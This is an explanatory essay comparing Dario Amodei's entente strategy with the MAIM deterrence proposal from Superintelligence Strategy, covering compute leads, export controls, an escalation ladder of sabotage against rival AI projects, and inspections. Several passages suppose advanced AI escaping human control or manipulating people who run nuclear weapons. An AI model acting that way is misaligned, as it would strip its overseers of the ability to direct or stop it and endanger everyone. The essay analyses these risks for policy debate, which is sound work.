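# MAIM Deterrence and Dario Amodei's Democratic Entente as Strategies for Advanced AI

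## Why both strategies expect an AI lead to decide the balance of power

The entente strategy and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are rival proposals for how states should handle artificial intelligence powerful enough to upset the balance of power. Dario Amodei's entente is a coalition of democracies that would gain a commanding lead in AI and use that lead to bargain with other states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that rivals would sabotage any such bid for dominance, and it aims to make that threat the basis of stability.

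Both camps expect AI to take over much of AI research, and both think a small lead could then grow large enough for one state to dominate the rest. Someone who rejects those claims has little reason to adopt either plan.

### The authors and their interests

Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, set out the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the central passage, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in his critique *The Hopium Wars*, a coalition of democracies seeks "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that surpass top experts in most fields and run in millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He developed the strategy in further essays through June 2026, and Anthropic published a similar paper in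 May 2026.

Amodei has a commercial stake in the argument because denying chips to Chinese developers weakens Anthropic's competitors. When he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, his interviewer raised the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of a mission is marketing. His stake is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about China against outside measurements, though it does not refute the argument.

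*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed MAIM in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang then led Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He now leads AI at Meta, so one of the three people who proposed deterring bids for AI dominance runs a laboratory that competes at the frontier. Hendrycks also mentions advising an AI company in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). In September 2025, he and his colleague Adam Khoja defended MAIM in a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his center funds.

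### How a short lead could grow

Building AI is largely intellectual work, such as studying results, thinking of changes, writing code and running experiments. An AI system that can do this work speeds up the development of its successor, which does the work better still. The first developer to have such a system then improves its AI faster than its rivals, and a lead that might have stayed at a few months begins to widen. An early version of this idea came from Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that machines with human abilities would soon outstrip people. The mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion".

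Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. They distinguish it from AI-assisted research, where people still direct the work. As an illustration, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. On paper, that equals the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. Hendrycks told Frazier that OpenAI had perhaps 200. Experiments would still take time and chips however fast the AIs think, but their argument does not depend on such a large speedup. Even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If the process did not level off quickly, it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

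Amodei had said something similar two months before the MAIM paper, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He added that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

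Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote that line against Amodei's side. They take it as evidence that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and they conclude that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. They leave out the start of the sentence, where Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether the one-sided world would last and that there was "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. The full sentence shows that he took the mechanism seriously but did not yet count on it. That hedge is absent from Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which describes an advantage in chips that compounds into better algorithms, "and from there into a durable lead in AI itself".

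Neither camp regards a recursion as safe. Amodei wants mandatory testing of advanced models for automated research that could make other dangers worse and for loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone runs a recursion at full speed. They argue that a rival has cause for alarm whether the leader succeeds or fails. They also fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe rather than fall behind. By comparison, when some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million.

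### Compute and export controls

Compute means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI, and the processing power those chips supply. It matters because of scaling laws, the finding that more training yields smoothly better results. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower the price of each level, but he argues that developers spend the savings on smarter models, so demand for chips keeps rising. Once AI does the research, compute matters more, because chips run the researchers as well as the experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, and that a nation's power may come to depend on how many chips it has to run them.

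Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries. The United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023, when it banned the H800, an Nvidia chip that the earlier rules had allowed. Amodei considers well-enforced controls the most important factor in whether one side or two will have powerful AI. China makes its own chips, but comparatively few. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing performance of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, also calls for chip controls, chiefly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

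### What a lead would buy

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side can launch a nuclear first strike without being destroyed in return, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to hit back. Submarines and mobile launchers help ensure this because an attacker cannot find them all. MAD protects a state even when its economy and conventional forces are much weaker than its rival's. Whether an AI lead would bring dominance therefore depends on what would happen to the other side's nuclear deterrent, as well as on whether the leader would be richer or better armed.

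Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" is power over all other states, great enough to cancel their nuclear deterrents. A missile defence that stopped any retaliatory strike could confer it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, without predicting a particular invention, and compare a state with sole possession of it to the Conquistadors among the Aztecs.

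In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence, and so on. He wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The comparison leaves out nuclear weapons. A lagging nation with missile submarines would be in a much better position than the swordsmen. The difference between subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly is whether a three-year lead would be enough to neutralise those submarines.

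### Doubts about a decisive lead

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could carry one of them to superintelligence and leave the other "in the dust". They are right that a narrow gap today is little guide to the gap after a recursion, but the size of that later gap depends on how steep the recursion is and how soon the follower can start one too. Hendrycks had told Frazier that the race was now too close for anyone to assume a substantial lead, and he gave this as a reason against an American crash programme. Both remarks can be true, and together they imply that a decisive lead is possible but that neither side can know in advance which of them will gain it.

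The entente side has doubts as well. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Amodei argued in 2025 that if the two countries had equally good AI, China might still pull ahead because it could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. If so, its industrial base could presumably also offset a modest deficit in AI.

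A broader objection from military history is that most wars are limited, and political will often matters more in them than equipment. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not win either war. This objection weakens the case for subnuclear dominance more than the case for strategic monopoly, because a state that can disarm its rivals does not need to outlast them. Still, it suggests that many AI leads would be less decisive than either strategy expects.

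### The position in late 2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ partly because some measure it in months and others in scores. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. The same month, Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gave a figure of about 3% in October. The two kinds of estimate are compatible because a small difference in scores can take months of work to close.

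The choice of abilities to test also matters. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) wrote that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of front-end coding. British and American government testers measured its hacking ability, which is closer to what a defence ministry would care about. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

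Press reports in autumn 2026 increasingly suggested a wider gap between American and Chinese models. On 26 October, the South Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro just three points behind the best American model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 6 November, VnExpress (2026) reported new tests by the same firm under the headline *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* ("China's open AI models may be weaker than estimated"). By 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months. He blamed several factors, including export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

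Much of the evidence on the automation of AI research comes from the developers themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. In June Amodei wrote that AI now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line. He expected powerful AI if the scaling laws held for another year or two, slightly later than the 2026 or 2027 he had named in January 2025. Chinese commentators see the same trend. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a December article on why American models are ahead again, calls recursive self-improvement the new logic of the competition and urges China to build its own self-sufficient research loop. But the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't show who chooses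 the experiments or how much faster the research goes as a result.

The size of the lead depends heavily on that speed. Suppose the leader starts a recursion that runs at ten times today's pace, and the follower, still at today's pace, needs four months to reach the same starting point. By then the leader has made as much progress as 40 months would bring at today's pace, which exceeds the three years in Amodei's comparison. With a nine-month head start, the lead would be equivalent to seven and a half years. The lead shrinks if progress levels off early or if the follower steals the leader's model. If AI speeds up research about equally on both sides, without a recursion on either, the leader stays months ahead.

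## The entente: how a coalition of democracies would gain and use a lead

Amodei describes the entente strategy in a single paragraph of *Machines of Loving Grace* and calls it his "current guess". A coalition of democracies would gain a lead by securing the supply chain for AI, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use that lead to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and to offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competing than facing a stronger enemy.

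### Atoms for Peace and "eternal 1991"

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons with it. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. Civilian and military uses of AI are probably even harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Sharing chips or models would carry a considerable risk of arming the recipients, unlike sharing finished medicines.

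If the plan works, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. Francis Fukuyama had by then proposed that liberal democracy might have triumphed for good, which Amodei admits "hasn't happened yet". Amodei also recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China. He is more hopeful about AI because democracies with better systems could offer people in autocracies uncensored information and AI services that their rulers could not block. He imagines everyone carrying a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

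This makes the bargain less attractive to the governments meant to eventually accept it. They would give up the military competition and also face a technology that Amodei hopes will loosen their hold on power. In his January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the scientific and medical benefits of AI. That is a milder aim than spreading democracy, and Beijing would have to guess which one the coalition was pursuing. He also doesn't specify what giving up the competition would involve, such as whether governments would have to hand over chips or admit inspectors.

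Amodei says in a footnote that "entente" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute, that lays out roughly the same strategy. No paper of that title seems to have appeared, and two RAND researchers have since argued for a quite different strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks, would endanger the United States. They would rather make the AI ecosystem more resilient. The name came from RAND, but that is poor evidence that RAND's researchers endorse the plan.

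### Keeping chips from China

Most of Amodei's later writing on the strategy concerns chips. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the case for strong export controls to the incoming Trump administration in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*. They expected AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027 (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025).

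Later that month Amodei conceded that controls would never stop all chip smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and some of them had probably entered China illegally. But he expected powerful AI to need millions of chips, and he thought it would be hard to hide even $10 billion of trade. In May 2026 Anthropic noted that American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, a quarter of the amount Amodei had thought would be hard to hide.

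Chinese companies could also rent the chips. In February 2025 Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk that this was "of less immediate concern" to him, because the United States could cut off rented chips at once, while a country that owned them could keep making models. He added that someone would eventually have to stop it, at least at scale. However, a cut-off would not affect models that a company had already trained. In May 2026 Anthropic listed foreign data centres among the first loopholes to close. It cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

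Denying chips to China can work only temporarily. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. In January 2026 he wrote that chip controls could slow China by a few years at most. The entente therefore depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If it took until 2040, the coalition would have annoyed China for 15 years and might still have no lead.

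### The target for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028 and estimates the American lead in each. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China then puts its AI to use faster and wins customers in poorer countries with cheap systems that are good enough.

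Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's production is much wider, but the estimate compares how much compute the two countries could use.

By a rough calculation, 11 times the compute could give a lead of that length. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a country with one eleventh of the compute would need about 21 months to match the leader's current model. If its supply of chips also doubled every year, it would need about 14 months. Both figures fall within Anthropic's range, so the target is at least consistent with the estimate. This assumes that both countries find better methods equally fast. Theft would shorten the lead, but Anthropic expects the side with more chips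 to find better methods faster, which would lengthen it.

Other parts of the plan have made less progress than chip denial. The Trump administration promotes exports of American AI, which serves Anthropic's aim of getting other countries to build on it, though selling products is less ambitious than sharing the benefits of powerful AI. By May the White House had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against the practice. Two further bills on chip controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH, were still pending in June. The coalition itself, with common rules and a promise of mutual defence, remains a proposal.

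### Military superiority and the rules for members

The 2024 passage does not mention nuclear weapons, although they are the obvious way to deter a superior army. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei was unsure that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", because powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who run the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. Amodei offered this as a reason to fear a Chinese lead, but a Chinese strategist could fear a democratic lead for the same reason.

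He also worried about what democracies would do with such power at home. Among those who might use AI to seize power, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and companies like his own fourth. An army of drones needs few operators, so a leader could turn it on the public without relying on many soldiers to obey. Amodei compared armed democracies to an immune system, which people need even though it can attack them. He would let them use AI for defence except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. For fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, he asked for great care and oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

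In June 2026 Amodei made some of these limits more specific. He proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the purchase of bulk personal data for surveillance. A person facing adverse government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. He also set out terms for the coalition:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.
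- They coordinate their safety rules and their tracking of misuse, such as attempts by terrorists to build biological weapons.
- They help to defend one another, including with drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wants for the United States.
- They spread the economic benefits, for example by aligning their approval of new drugs, and work together on job losses.

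The conditions for membership have changed since 2024, when countries had to support a strategy to promote democracy. Under the June terms, a country that is "less naturally aligned" can join if it meets the coalition's standards, and each member keeps full authority over its own affairs. A mild autocracy could presumably qualify by giving up AI surveillance. These terms are easier to accept, but Amodei does not say who would judge whether members comply. The United States would be the hardest case because it has most of the best models and much of the technology behind the chips, so smaller members could do little if it broke the rules. Amodei wrote in January that safeguards were eroding in some democracies.

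### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argues that nobody can win this contest. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If the West scales quickly, he argues, China will almost certainly do the same, and each will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He expects the first AGI to then escape control, so it would not matter which country built it.

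Tegmark bases the claim about control on the state of research in 2024. Companies mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi to keep quiet about his views. AGI would probably combine language models with memory, tools and other software, and research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He rejects the idea that a company might be keeping one secret from competitors, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control its AI.

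Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Countries would move ahead quickly with tools that met national safety standards, much as they license drugs and aircraft. Developers could not build AGI until they could show, with numbers, that it was safe. Regulators already require this of jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. The standards would cover development as well as release, because uncontrolled AGI could do harm before anyone sold it. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then jointly press all other countries to adopt them.

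The comparison with drugs is weakest at that last step. A country that licenses a dangerous drug harms its own patients, whereas one that licenses a dangerous but controllable AI may gain a better army. Each government therefore has a reason to set its standards slightly lower than the other's. Amodei made this point in January 2026, writing that authoritarian countries would "simply keep going" if democratic companies stopped, and that he knew of no way to enforce a halt.

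Amodei and Tegmark disagree less about regulation than this suggests. By June, Amodei wanted an agency based on the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block models that failed outside tests. He would still let companies build a model and then look for unacceptable risks, whereas Tegmark would make them prove it safe before building it.

How bad the race looks depends mostly on the chance of losing control of AGI. If loss of control is close to certain, as Tegmark believes, a lead is worthless. Amodei wrote in January that safety research had "a good chance" of paying off in time, and on that view, who builds AGI first matters a great deal. But the danger Tegmark describes would remain if the United States alone pulled out of the race, since an uncontrolled Chinese AGI would threaten Americans as much as an American one. His approach therefore requires an agreement, or at least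 parallel restraint, while Amodei's requires a lead, and for whoever holds it to use it to be careful.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Anthropic argues that a close race undermines caution, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but they provide little evidence about whether American companies could control a much more powerful system.

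In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had said that with a two-year lead, "maybe" the United States could spend six months making its own AI safe. It could get such a lead by going faster or by holding China back. Going faster uses up the time that the lead is meant to provide, so he preferred to hold China back with export controls. He admitted that the idea might prove futile.

A coalition with a 24-month lead could use six months of it to be careful and still be well ahead. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so using six would leave a lead of one month. Under the plan, the coalition would therefore build a long lead first, partly by "scaling quickly", and be careful later. If dangerous AI arrives while the lead is still under a year, the coalition will have raced before it had enough of a lead to be careful.

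A lead over China also does nothing to slow the race between American companies. Each company's nearest rivals are American, so one that paused for six months would lose its place to another. Amodei answers that a single law can bind them all, which is impossible between the United States and China. The distinction is fair, but in January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation.

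Amodei's own position has changed. In January he called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and hoped only for a slight moderation. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" because AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Amodei probably would not have needed to write the essay if the American lead had been allowing more caution, as planned.

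The companies have begun to discuss how a slowdown might work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" on its models and cross each limit only when it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One limit would be set on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures. He also pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could presumably stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

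Outsiders may at least be able to see how companies use their time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where the company's compute goes. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. The compute figures should be the most useful for judging Amodei's claim, because a company using its lead for safety would probably move chips to safety work or leave some capability research undone.

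Critics attacked Amodei's September essay from both directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the plan would throw away the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei also still wanted to deny China chips, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry objected. Leavy's complaint may be the most awkward for the entente, because a government that has told voters for years that it must stay ahead of China will struggle to explain why it is giving up six months.

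### The countries outside

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation but finds the international half of the June essay much weaker. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but proposes a club of friendly states, whereas rival states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors. Ryan argues that a closed coalition cannot see what happens in the countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. A virus designed with AI would spread to members and non-members alike, and poor countries with weak hospitals would probably suffer most. The June essay mentions these countries only once, as recipients of benefits. The 2024 essay gives the developing world a whole section but still treats it mostly as a recipient.

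Ryan would start a United Nations process on verification before the next big advance and give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He admits that verification is hard, and takes this as a reason to begin early. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after years of work.

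The nuclear record only partly supports Amodei. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive technology, and it has worked alongside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ever since. Amodei's chip controls resemble the group's restrictions, so a suppliers' club and a global institution can coexist.

Amodei does not appear to have replied directly to Ryan, but he has discussed wider cooperation. He told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things 10% safer and that governments should pursue that 10%. He understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and had met little interest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he named biological weapons as one area where global restraint had some chance, because dictators fear bioterrorism too. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major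 Powers* reports that in December 2026 he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted it would last.

None of this answers Ryan's point about legitimacy. Amodei could give a better answer on verification than he has, because the coalition can withhold chips without China's consent and without inspections. That works only until China can make enough good chips of its own, which he expects to take years rather than decades. After that, the coalition would need the inspections Ryan wants, and negotiators for the Biological Weapons Convention spent most of a decade trying to agree on inspections and failed.

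## MAIM: how the threat of sabotage would hold rivals back

Amodei expects the states outside his coalition to accept its lead eventually, because resisting would leave them worse off. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect those states to sabotage the coalition's AI projects before its lead becomes decisive. In their view, large AI projects are too exposed to survive such attacks, and a government that understands this will not make a bid for dominance.

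### Why a rival would attack

Suppose a state sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its system, it may gain a strategic monopoly, and every other state's survival would then depend on it. If the rival loses control, the system may threaten everyone, including countries that took no part in the race. Either outcome endangers the state, so it can decide to act without working out which is more likely.

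Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence peacefully. Even America's allies would have reason to fear a recursion, since an alliance would not protect them from an AI that nobody controls.

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to hold back its own project as well as its rival's, but one that mainly fears domination by a rival has a reason to stop only the rival, and it might sabotage competitors while racing ahead itself. MAIM can prevent this only if governments are worried enough about losing control, or if both sides are vulnerable enough to sabotage.

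Frontier AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. These data centres cannot be hidden the way missile submarines can. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

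### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for any attack that disables or degrades a rival's AI project, and they rank the options by severity. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It could then escalate to covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or underperform without revealing that anyone interfered, and then to overt cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are more severe, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The most severe option is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

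Starting with a mild measure gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that measure is enough. It also takes time, which is a problem if the project is moving quickly.

The obvious defence is to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre. If an ordinary one took two years, the buried one would take six to ten, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. It would also cost far more, leaving less money for chips. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

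This is a good argument against burying one enormous data centre, but a weaker one against spreading the work over many ordinary ones. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could move training elsewhere after an attack or distribute it from the start. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker who only wants to stop one recursion would need to hit that many targets only if the developer could restart it at any of them.

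### Keeping both sides vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this vulnerability deliberately, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The two countries limited their defences against each other's missiles so that both would remain exposed to retaliation. A similar understanding on AI would discourage states from fortifying their largest projects.

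The analogy with missile defence is weaker for computer security. Satellites could detect missile defences, and probably a giant data centre being built underground, but they can't detect a company improving its passwords. Companies also have good reasons to keep thieves out, and MAIM's supporters want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM could advise against "cybersecurity level 5", the strictest grade, so that rival states can still see in. AI companies would then need security good enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to admit Chinese intelligence, which would be hard to achieve and awkward to explain to Congress.

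The other stabilising measures are easier to defend. Governments would declare the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They would build large data centres in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. They would also accept inspections, which could show whether a data centre was running a consumer chatbot or an intelligence recursion.

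Inspection is the hardest of these to achieve. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential models and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually confirm compliance without revealing secrets. That would meet the Chinese objection, but the tools would have to exist and have both sides' trust before the crisis they are meant to prevent.

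### A forecast, a proposal and an intended end

MAIM is both a prediction and advice, though Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell which it is. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default, meaning that states already have the motive and the means to disable a threatening project. They propose making that situation safer through the measures above, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

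*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by Hendrycks and Schmidt in TIME, is more cautious about the timing, saying "we expect it will become the default regime". The future tense seems right. A state may have secret plans to sabotage its rival, but they do not deter the rival until it knows about them. The denial about attacks also has limits, because a threat works only if the target believes someone would carry it out.

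The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation, which includes the chip controls, is aimed at terrorists and rogue states, whom the threat of a maiming attack might not restrain. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, including by making more chips at home. A state following the strategy would therefore still build a great deal of AI, but would hold back from any project that could give it power over everyone else.

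The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will lead to détente, a lasting easing of tension, in which states could run a recursion slowly and supervise it together. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs to hold for "some years", until verification can support something more stable. The plan is therefore to delay superintelligence until states can build it under less pressure.

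### Does sabotage cost more than giving up?

In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argued that a state would lose its AI programme at "essentially the same costs" whether it halted the programme itself or carried on and suffered a maiming attack, so it might as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection against sabotage instead of research, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja would also direct the threat at especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so a state could avoid sabotage by using slower methods.

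The point about slower methods is the best part of the reply, because a state need not choose between racing and having no AI at all. But it doesn't explain why a state that wants dominance would settle for less. Suppose dominance is worth *V* to the state, sabotage stops a bid with probability *p*, and a failed bid leaves the state *C* worse off than never trying. The bid is worth making whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pC*. If *C* is zero, as the RAND objection implies, any chance of success makes the bid worth making. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, *C* must be more than a ninth of *V* to deter the bid, and "Superintelligence Strategy" says dominance could mean power over the whole world.

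Some of that harm could come from losing data centres that also run ordinary AI services, but the rest would probably have to come from the top of the escalation ladder. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the action succeeds. He points out that denial is usually more stable, and that if sabotage can only delay a project, MAIM has to rely on punishment, with a much higher risk of war.

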